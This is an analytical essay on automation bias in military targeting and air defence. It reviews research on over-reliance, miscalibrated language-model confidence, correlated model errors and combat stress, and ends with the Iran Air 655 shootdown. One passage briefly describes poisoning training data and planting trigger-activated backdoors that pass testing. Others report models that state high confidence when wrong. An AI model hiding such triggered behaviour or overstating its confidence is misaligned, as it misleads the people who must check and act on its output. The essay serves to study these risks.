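Checking a machine less as it improves can be sensible. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives one wrong recommendation in five, and an aid that is right 99% of the time gives one in 100. If each check takes two minutes and catches any error, an analyst needs ten minutes on average to find an error at 80% and more than three hours at 99%. That time might save more lives if the analyst spent it on other targets. Reduced checking becomes complacency only when the analyst checks less than the aid's reliability and the stakes justify.

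Experience also makes checking feel pointless, because an analyst who checks the video for 50 correct labels finds each time that the effort changed nothing. The analyst may then watch the next video expecting to see a launcher, so the rare error is unexpected.

Lyell and Coiera's review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, taking this to suggest that higher accuracy paradoxically makes automation bias more likely.

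That may be right, but the constantly accurate aid was both more accurate on average and more predictable. People may have watched the other aid more closely because its performance kept changing. To isolate the effect of accuracy, an experiment would have to compare aids that are equally predictable but wrong at different rates. This matters for a unit that updates its software, since an update could make the aid more accurate but less predictable, at least for a while.

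### When a better aid produces worse decisions

Whether reduced checking does more harm than the better aid does good depends on the size of each change. If the person never rejects correct advice, and always reaches the right decision after spotting an error, the share of decisions that go wrong is

undetected error = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − human detection rate).

The detection rate is the share of the aid's errors that the person catches. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

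| Aid's accuracy | Errors the person catches | Undetected errors per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8 |
| 85% | 40% | 9 |
| 95% | 30% | 3.5 |

Raising the aid's accuracy from 80% to 85% makes the result slightly worse, because the aid makes a quarter fewer errors but the share of them that the person misses rises by half. To match the result at 80%, the person would have to catch about 47% of the errors. At 95% accuracy, the pair does much better than at 80%, even though the person catches only 30% of the errors. Any aid that is more than 92% accurate would do better unchecked than the 80% accurate aid does with a person checking it. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make the result worse, but a large one is hard to cancel out through complacency alone.

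For comparison, students in the 1999 flight task caught about 47% of the failures of an aid that was 88% accurate, which left about six undetected errors per 100 events. According to *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), most studies of medical decision support find that it improves performance overall, but researchers often overlook the new errors it introduces.

The share of a system's errors that an operator catches can fall even if the operator is as careful as before. Developers often fix obvious errors first, so the errors that remain may be harder to spot. A classifier that no longer confuses buses with launchers may still confuse long lorries under netting with launchers, and the analyst might make the same mistake. If the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 40% after an update, a commander can't conclude from that figure alone that the staff have become complacent.

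A single detection rate can also obscure the difference between wrong and missing advice, which Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examine separately in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. An analyst can catch a false label just by looking at the marked vehicle, but has to search unmarked images to find a missed launcher.

The formula also gives only the rate of undetected errors, but deaths depend on the total. The first aid in the table produces 80 undetected errors in 1,000 recommendations. The 95% accurate aid produces them at less than half that rate, but if it leads a headquarters to process 3,000 recommendations in the same time, the total rises to 105.

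## False assumptions about what machines know and check

Whether an analyst opens the drone video depends partly on how often they think the software errs, what they think it has already checked, and who they expect to look at the target after them. Kahn and colleagues list users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities and limits as a significant contributor to harm, although knowing more about AI has no simple effect on how much people rely on it.

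Six common beliefs lead mainly to over-reliance because they make checking seem unnecessary. People assume that the machine is nearly perfect, that it checks its own inputs, that it will be as accurate in battle as it was in tests, that fluent output is accurate, that two systems which agree are independent, and that a human approver will catch whatever the machine misses. The belief that one error proves a machine useless leads people to reject it instead.

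### The machine is nearly perfect

According to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people commonly assume that a machine is perfect when they have not seen it work and have no data about it, perhaps because they are thinking of what they would gain if it were. Everyday software encourages this assumption, since a calculator, for example, multiplies correctly every time unless it is broken. But a classifier estimates from patterns, so it will mislabel some lorries even when nothing is wrong with it.

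*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation also increased reliance on aids when that reliance was unwarranted.

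The perfect automation schema is the usual explanation for this swing. People know that humans make mistakes but expect machines not to, so they lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

Later experiments cast doubt on both parts of that account. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested more than 800 people on loan decisions, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant. Participants received recommendations from a supposed AI, a conventional decision-support system or a human expert, and half saw one obvious error. In all three experiments they trusted the human most. On the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 for the expert and 65.7 for the AI. Participants also estimated their adviser's reliability on that task at 77%, when it was actually 90% or 100%. Seeing an error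 reduced trust, but no more for the machines than for the human.

Differences in who the machine was compared with may explain part of the disagreement. Rieger and his co-authors point out that their human adviser was an expert, unlike the human partners in earlier studies. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, a later paper by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, reports an online experiment that also included a human novice. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI and the AI more than the novice. A commander might therefore overestimate a classifier that replaces a new recruit, but underestimate the same classifier if it replaces a veteran imagery analyst.

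### One error shows that it is useless

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire that separately measures two attitudes toward automation. One is high expectations. The other is all-or-none thinking, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as the belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all. In two studies, people answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Scores on the two scales were weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after errors.

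Research that included F-16 pilots, whose aircraft have a system that automatically avoids ground collisions, linked trust to high expectations but not to all-or-none thinking. High expectations therefore seem to matter more for how much people trust a machine in general.

An armed force could not yet use this questionnaire to choose its operators. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, in research for the US Air Force, note that answers to its items have not agreed well with one another. They wrote a more consistent version, but it predicted trust only about as well as the old one.

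The Air Force has also found some support for the idea that people judge machines more harshly. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) found that robot partners lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners after letting someone down, and that failures of ability had a much stronger effect than failures of goodwill or honesty. These results may not conflict with Rieger's, because Alarcon studied robots as teammates, whereas Rieger's participants received advice.

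A single error can be strong evidence that an aid is unreliable, or almost none, depending on the aid's earlier record. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or bad, meaning right 60% of the time. If its first recommendation is wrong, the chance that it is bad rises to 89%, because bad aids make errors eight times as often. If the error follows 19 correct recommendations, the odds are more than 700 to 1 that the aid is good, and an operator who abandons it then is ignoring its record.

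Some aids do deserve rejection. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid whose reliability falls below about 70–75% may leave people worse off than no aid. An error can also expose a fault that will recur. For example, a classifier might begin to label every netted lorry a "launcher" after a software update. Operators should then stop trusting the classifier on netted lorries, but could perhaps keep using it for ships.

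### It checks its own inputs

Ordinary programs check some of their inputs. A spreadsheet can reject a letter in a column of numbers, and a navigation app warns its user when it loses the satellite signal. People can easily assume that a much more advanced system checks much more.

A format check doesn't show whether an entry is accurate. If a depot became a clinic three years ago and nobody updated the database, its coordinates and label would still pass the check, and targeting software could rank the building like any other depot. The software can warn that the entry is old only if someone recorded its date and programmed the warning, yet some users of Maven reportedly expected it to flag stale data.

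Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show how automated systems can act on bad data without checking it. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, by two US military officers and a civilian researcher, describes how wrong readings from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow led flight-control software to push the aircraft into repeated dives. The software responded to the readings as its designers intended, but it used only one of each aircraft's two sensors at a time, so it could not detect that they disagreed.

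An enemy can supply such numbers on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that an enemy can deceive sensors during an operation or corrupt the training data beforehand so that the model learns to behave wrongly in ways that are hard to detect. They warn that corrupt or outdated data can feed directly into decisions to use force even when a human formally remains in control.

### Test accuracy carries over to the battlefield

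A figure such as "95% accurate" describes how a machine performed on a particular mix of objects. People can mistake it for a fixed property of the machine, like a rifle's weight. If the mix changes, the same machine's alerts will be right more or less often.

Suppose an air-defence unit sees 1,000 aircraft tracks, of which 20 are hostile. Its aid has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it alerts on 90% of hostile tracks, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it gives no alert for 95% of the others.

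| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or about 27%. Hostile tracks are so rare that false alerts outnumber true ones, as false matches did among the covered vehicles. The aid is about 95% accurate overall, since it handles 949 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, but an operator who hears that figure may wrongly conclude that an alert is 95% likely to be right.

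That conclusion could have been correct on the test range. If the testers made half of their 1,000 tracks hostile, the same aid would give 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so an alert would be right about 95% of the time. Alerts are less reliable in the field because a smaller share of the tracks is hostile, even if the aid distinguishes them just as well. If decoys or poor weather then cut its specificity to 90%, it would give 98 false alerts in the field, and an alert would be right only about 16% of the time.

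Misreading these figures can also lead crews to reject the aid. In the field, three alerts in a row would all be false about 39% of the time even if the aid worked exactly as specified, so a crew might reasonably feel that it is useless. But an alert raises the chance that a track is hostile from 2% to 27%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to justify firing. By examining the 67 flagged tracks instead of all 1,000, the crew can find 18 of the 20 hostile ones.

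Tests can also mislead in other ways. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that if developers reward a system for recommendations consistent with existing doctrine, it may do poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. They also warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but changes when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced such hidden behaviour in experiments, and it can survive standard safety measures. More of the same testing might not find it.

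### Fluent or confident output is accurate output

A person who can explain in detail why a shape is a launcher has usually looked at many launchers, so fluency is a useful cue to what people know. A language model can produce the same kind of explanation without that experience, and its training may encourage it to sound sure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that the people whose ratings help train these models often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. Readers also take an unhedged statement as confident, so a model can sound certain without saying that it is.

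In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This overestimation shrank when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of answers that contained expressions of certainty. It put the chance of someone relying on a wrong answer worded this way at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, but people's tendency to trust long or confident answers too much does not depend on the model.

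Newer models can sometimes give useful probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models scored worse than the guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models.

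A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong on harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 unsolved problems in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model's stated chance of resolving them averaged 62%, but it resolved about 10%. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve, so an analyst could have used its confidence to decide which answers to examine first, but not to decide whether an answer was good enough to act on.

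A model's confidence may not even show which of its answers are more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models that tried to infer a writer's age from a text, found that in five of them confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. One model diagnosed its own mistakes in detail but was still the least accurate and most confident in a blind test. With some of these models, a headquarters that sent only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would not be selecting the answers most likely to be wrong.

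Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on a task closer to military staff work than geometry or writers' ages. The models had to find and combine facts from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, six leading models answered 83–89% of the questions correctly. With irrelevant documents added, they answered 68–81% correctly, and on questions that required five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. The models' stated confidence was much the same whether they were right or wrong. Although the documents were about finance, an intelligence file resembles the folder with irrelevant documents more than the one without them. Sánchez works for a technology company and reports that some conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

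People who treat confidence as accuracy can also reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best-calibrated models in ConfidenceBench, was slightly too cautious on every type of question. A commander who acts only on confident answers would discard some correct ones from such a model, and might prefer a worse model that sounds more certain.

### Two systems that agree are independent

Intelligence staff look for agreement between sources because it is normally a good reason for confidence, but that agreement loses its value when the sources share an origin.

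Suppose an analyst gives a vehicle a one-in-five chance of being a launcher, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a radio intercept arrives that is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is a lorry. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%. The targeting software then flags the same vehicle. If the analyst counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16 to 4, or 80%. But if the software flagged the vehicle only because it used the same intercept, the analyst has counted the intercept twice, and the probability should still be 50%.

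Data fusion makes this mistake hard to avoid, because the analyst may see a confidence score without seeing which reports produced it.

Two systems can also share errors without sharing any reports, because their developers trained them on similar material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of small models making rough numerical estimates, though it fell to about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

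In the launcher example, suppose two classifiers each mislabel 20% of lorries and 20% of launchers, and both label the vehicle a "launcher". If their errors are independent, the first label raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 20% to 50%, and the second raises it to 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, one classifier repeats about 82% of the other's mistakes, and the second label raises the probability only to about 54%. Image classifiers may not share errors to the same degree as language models that forecast events, so a unit would need to measure the correlation for its own systems.

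Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so a second model may become less useful as a check on the first as models improve.

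### A human will catch what the machine misses

Requiring a person to approve each strike can make everyone else less careful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call it a "flawed presumption" that decision support preserves human judgement because it doesn't itself use force. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the human in the loop gives "a false sense of security", since putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

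An approver who sees only the software's summary cannot verify it and may assume that someone else has. War on the Rocks describes this in the 737 MAX case, where Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing's certification.

A second check may not reduce errors if it makes both people less careful. Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst working alone catches 50 of 100 wrong recommendations. If an approver independently catches half of the rest, 25 get through. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30% of the errors they see, 49 get through, about as many as with the analyst alone. People do sometimes respond to protection this way. War on the Rocks cites research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, but adds that later work found a less clear-cut link between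 safety measures and risk-taking.

Sometimes human intervention makes matters worse. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the aircraft's computer is better at the task and manual correction makes a crash more likely. But a catapult launch follows physical laws, and CSET distinguishes predictions based on such laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which nobody has accurate models. A person may well improve a decision about whether the men around a lorry are soldiers, if they can see the video and have time to watch it.

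## What combat stress does to judgement and reliance

People in combat often lack that time. They may also be afraid, have too much to do, or have gone a night without sleep. The word "stress" covers all of these, although they affect judgement in different ways. The crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, faced several of them at once. Most experiments vary only one, so they provide more evidence about the effects of a short deadline or a sleepless night alone than about the two together.

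### Arousal and the narrowing of attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed the cue-utilisation hypothesis, which is still the usual starting point for explaining what stress does to attention. He argued that people use fewer cues as their arousal rises, arousal being the alertness and bodily activation that come with fear or excitement. They first stop using cues that are irrelevant to the task, so moderate arousal can improve their performance. If arousal keeps rising, they start to miss relevant cues too.

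Suppose an analyst has the software's label, drone video, radio traffic, a map and a chat window about the next shift. Mild arousal might stop the analyst from reading the chat, which does no harm. Stronger arousal might also stop them from checking the radio traffic, or from noticing people unloading sacks at the edge of the video. As arousal rises, a judgement that needs five sources should therefore get worse sooner than one that needs only two.

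A 1971 experiment by Gershon Weltman and colleagues fits this account. They put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers performed as well as a control group on a task in the centre of their view, but they missed more lights at the edge.

Critics of Easterbrook's hypothesis doubt that a single quantity called arousal can explain such results. In 1970 Robert Hockey found that people working in loud noise detected more lights in the centre and fewer at the edges, but only when most of the lights appeared in the centre. Attention seemed to go wherever people expected a signal. Other researchers later had trouble reproducing the noise effect. Hockey also found that sleep loss made attention less selective, the opposite of what noise did. Critics also object that anxious people can become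 more easily distracted, especially by anything threatening, whereas the hypothesis implies that distractions should be the first thing they stop noticing.

In a 2004 review of stress research for NASA, Mark Staal reported that stress tends to narrow attention to whatever a person treats as most important or threatening. People under stress also consider fewer alternatives and fall back on familiar responses, though well-practised skills hold up better. The strength of these effects depends on the kind of stress and how the person interprets the situation.

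Under stress, a person who treats the AI's label as the main cue may attend to little else. An analyst who always starts with the video, and so treats that as the main cue, might keep watching it and ignore the label. The research on narrowing does not show which is more likely, because the early experiments used lights and dials, and nobody in them received advice.

### Threat

Danger can make people look at fewer options even when they have plenty of time. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. Students threatened with electric shocks more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically.

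If soldiers react as Keinan's students did, a crew given an extra minute may not spend it checking. But a possible shock in a laboratory is a much milder threat than an incoming missile, and the students had no machine to consult. The experiments on deadlines and AI described below put no one in danger, so any claim about how fear affects reliance is mostly a guess.

### Short deadlines

According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. The paper cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased dependence, as might be expected, and later work by Rieger and Manzey as showing the reverse.

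*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated drone task that varied how much time participants had and how reliable their automated aid was. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring reliable automation.

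*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) tested people who had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure reduced performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced performance only for people without the aid. In most conditions, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone. These results are weak evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, because they measure performance, which can fall whether people follow an aid more or less.

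A follow-up study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), recorded how much of each X-ray people looked at. The 45 novice participants uncovered each image bit by bit with a mouse, within either 5 or 10 seconds. Accuracy was 84% with the shorter limit and 90% with the longer one, and most of the difference came from missed weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, participants searched less of it before deciding if they had less time, and also if they had an aid. The two effects seemed to be separate, since the shorter limit did not make participants rely more on the aid.

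The missed weapons may partly reflect the scoring, because the researchers recorded "no weapon" whenever a participant ran out of time. A military system also needs a default for when nobody answers in time, and the choice between holding fire and engaging determines which kind of error a short deadline produces.

Rieger and his co-authors suggest two reasons why their results differ from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines, which may have forced people to follow the aid. The luggage aid was also right only 85% of the time, compared with 88% for participants working without it, so people had little reason to depend on it.

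In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could change their answers. They knew the system was right about 92% of the time. Their own first answers were right 65% of the time. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view.

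Hua and colleagues point out that people who had seen the photographs for less time also made more mistakes, and so disagreed with the system more often, which could explain why they seemed to rely on it more under pressure. The reported averages imply that first answers were wrong about 37% of the time after a 2-second view and 32% after a 10-second view. If participants disagreed with the system about as often as they were wrong, they gave way in about 48% of disagreements after the shorter view and 46% after the longer one. Nearly all of the increase would then come from more frequent disagreement, and very little from a greater tendency to give way.

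The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to show whether haste makes people accept more of them. Participants' accuracy on the pairs it got wrong fell after they saw its verdict, by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second view and 31% after a 10-second view, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants deferred to the system far more often when they had been guessing than when they had felt certain, whether it was right or wrong.

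The participants in all these experiments were novices or members of the public. Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite as evidence of deference. The pathologists worked alone first and with the AI two weeks later. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The researchers measured how far each final estimate had moved from the expert's own earlier figure towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would end up at about 39% without a countdown and 42% with one. The difference is small, and some of it may not be reliance, because hurried estimates are probably noisier and the measure counts any difference between two estimates made a fortnight apart.

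Experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of that difference. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from a long queue of cases, not a countdown.

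The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Short deadlines consistently make people less accurate when they work alone, and sometimes make them rely more on a machine. That reliance is sensible if the machine is more accurate than a hurried person, but a crew may not know whether it is when the enemy has just changed its decoys.

### Fatigue

People can be tired without being rushed or in immediate danger. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty service members who had trained to find threats on the seabed. They kept the participants awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images for a particular type of object, once without help while rested and three times with software that circled possible targets. The software missed some targets and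 circled some harmless objects, at rates like those of systems already in service.

| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

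The participants used the software in much the same way throughout the night. There was good evidence that they rejected correct cues no more often when tired. The figures for false cues were less conclusive, and fitted a change about as well as no change. Participants followed correct cues more often than false ones by about 51 points when rested and 57 the next morning, so there is no sign that they became worse at telling the two apart.

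The operators' confidence ratings became less informative. By morning they felt surer of their false alarms than they had when rested, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy an object. A tired operator can therefore give a well-rested commander a misleading rating, even without making more mistakes than usual.

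Trust and reliance also came apart. Trust fell overnight, but participants rejected no more of the software's correct cues.

These results do not show that the software protected participants from fatigue, because they never did the task without it while tired. In earlier research by the same group, operators who had no such software also performed well through a night without sleep. The software had not helped participants in this study when they were rested, since they found about 79% of targets both with and without it. The sessions always ran in the same order, so practice could account for the faster times, and repeated false alarms for some of the lost trust. Smith and colleagues think fatigue more likely explains the change in trust, partly because participants' sense of familiarity with the software did not change. The study also tested only one night awake in a quiet booth, which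 is very different from a week of broken sleep under bombardment.

### Workload

An air-defence operator may have 30 seconds to identify one aircraft. A targeting analyst may have a whole shift but several hundred files. The analyst doesn't have to make any single decision quickly, but has little time for each on average and has to divide their attention.

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes how this could affect fighter pilots who supervise armed drones, perhaps as many as five each. If a drone's AI quickly offers a list of targets, a pilot who is also flying and fighting might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. Enemark reasons from how such systems would work and has no data on pilots. Experiments on workload have had mixed results. People doing several tasks at once check automation less, but interruptions and harder cases made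 no measurable difference to the medical students who prescribed drugs with software.

Heavy workload can also make people more likely to ignore the machine. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many were false. Checking each alert takes effort, and operators who repeatedly find nothing may stop checking.

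Part of the problem is a shortage of time. Suppose four reviewers together receive 60 recommendations an hour, and a full check of each takes 12 minutes. The reviewers have a combined 240 minutes each hour, enough to check 20 recommendations fully or to spend four minutes on each of the 60. Checking all 60 fully would take 12 reviewers.

Suppose six of the 60 recommendations are wrong, a full check catches 90% of errors, and no check rejects a correct recommendation. The results depend heavily on how the reviewers divide their time and what they do with the recommendations they don't reach.

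| How the reviewers use the hour | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Check 20 at random, approve the other 40 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Check the 20 most doubtful, which include four of the six errors, and approve the rest | 2.4 | 0 |
| Four minutes on each, catching 20% of errors | 4.8 | 0 |
| Four minutes on each, catching 50% of errors | 3.0 | 0 |
| Check 20 at random, hold the other 40 | 0.2 | 36 |

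Sixty four-minute checks have to catch more than 30% of errors to beat 20 full checks chosen at random. They may well fall short, because some checks can't be cut to a third of their length. If finding and opening the drone video takes five minutes, a reviewer who has only four won't see it and will probably read the software's summary instead. The office would then have a record of 60 reviews that included no independent evidence.

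Choosing the most doubtful cases to review works much better, if the reviewers can identify them. Holding back every unchecked recommendation is safest for the people who might be hit by mistake, but it also delays 36 correct recommendations an hour, which a commander under attack may not accept.

The hourly average also hides surges. If 30 of the recommendations arrive within ten minutes and all need an answer in that time, each gets 80 seconds.

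### How the effects could combine

These findings suggest how a careful analyst could approve a strike on the wrong object. The analyst has 80 seconds and skips the video, relying on the software's "missile launcher" label instead of judging the footage for themselves. As a result, they never see the people unloading sacks. Skipping the video feels safe because they assume the software has already compared the label with the latest footage.

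Researchers have tested the first step in this sequence, at least with novices, and found that the hurried luggage screeners searched less before deciding that a bag was safe. The evidence that people then use the recommendation to make up for searching less is mixed. Rice's participants depended on the aid more under pressure, the pathologists perhaps did slightly, and the luggage screeners did not.

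Many experiments show that people given automated advice miss cues that contradict it, as in the 1999 flight task. The claim that combat pressure makes this worse is an inference. The pathologists made harmful switches no more often with a countdown than without one, and the face-matching experiment had too few system errors to show whether pressure had an effect.

The least certain step is the last one, in which a false assumption makes the omission feel safe. The flight-task students who made more errors also tended to hold the aid responsible for the task, but they may have adopted that belief afterwards to excuse not looking. An analyst might also approve the strike without feeling safe. Enemark argues that people in fast, confusing situations may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine, and calls such trust "forced and therefore false". Correcting the analyst's beliefs about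 the software would help if a false assumption caused the omission, but it would do little for an analyst who felt forced to trust the software and needed more time or fewer files.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling half the participants what the software had and had not checked, then giving everyone the same short deadline. If the informed group opened the video more often, the false assumption would be part of the cause. None of the experiments described here did this or followed the same people through the whole sequence.

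Once a crew gets used to not checking the aid's output, the habit may persist, as Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model predicts. A crew that has come to regard the aid as useless has just as little time to examine an alert, and may make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real missile as another false alarm.

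## Two air-defence disasters: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

No experiment has followed one crew through all of those steps, but inquiries into two air-defence disasters show some of them in combat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was diving towards them, although their consoles showed it climbing. In 2003 American Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft that the Patriot software had classified as missiles. Both systems are older than the AI now used in targeting, but their crews also had to decide quickly what to believe.

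### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its usual route passed almost directly over the Vincennes.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to time what happened next. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines radar tracks with replies from aircraft transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, as Flight 655 did. Military aircraft can also use Mode II, and the ship's crew knew that Iranian F-14 fighters had sent the code 1100 in that mode.

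| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Continued to track it |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Reported Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told their commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
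| 10:22 | 25 miles, 8,400 feet | Repeated their warnings, then held fire at 20 miles |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report a descent, late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05 |

Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, when it was at 13,500 feet and still climbing. All 290 people on board died.

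Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he was directing the gun battle for most of that time. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. The crew had never been in combat. One officer kept pressing "engage" without first choosing a weapon, as the system required, and he got the sequence right only after Rogers had turned the key. He had not finished qualifying for his post, so inexperience may explain his mistake just as well as stress.

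### What Aegis did and did not identify

Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder code, but the crew entered the wrong identity, which the system then displayed. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, although some accounts say it did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

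These measurements were consistent with an airliner in its assigned corridor, but they did not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes followed civilian routes. Even so, the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

### How the first label survived

A standing order gave the "unknown assumed enemy" label to every aircraft leaving Iran, so an airliner started with the same label as a fighter, and the crew needed evidence to remove it.

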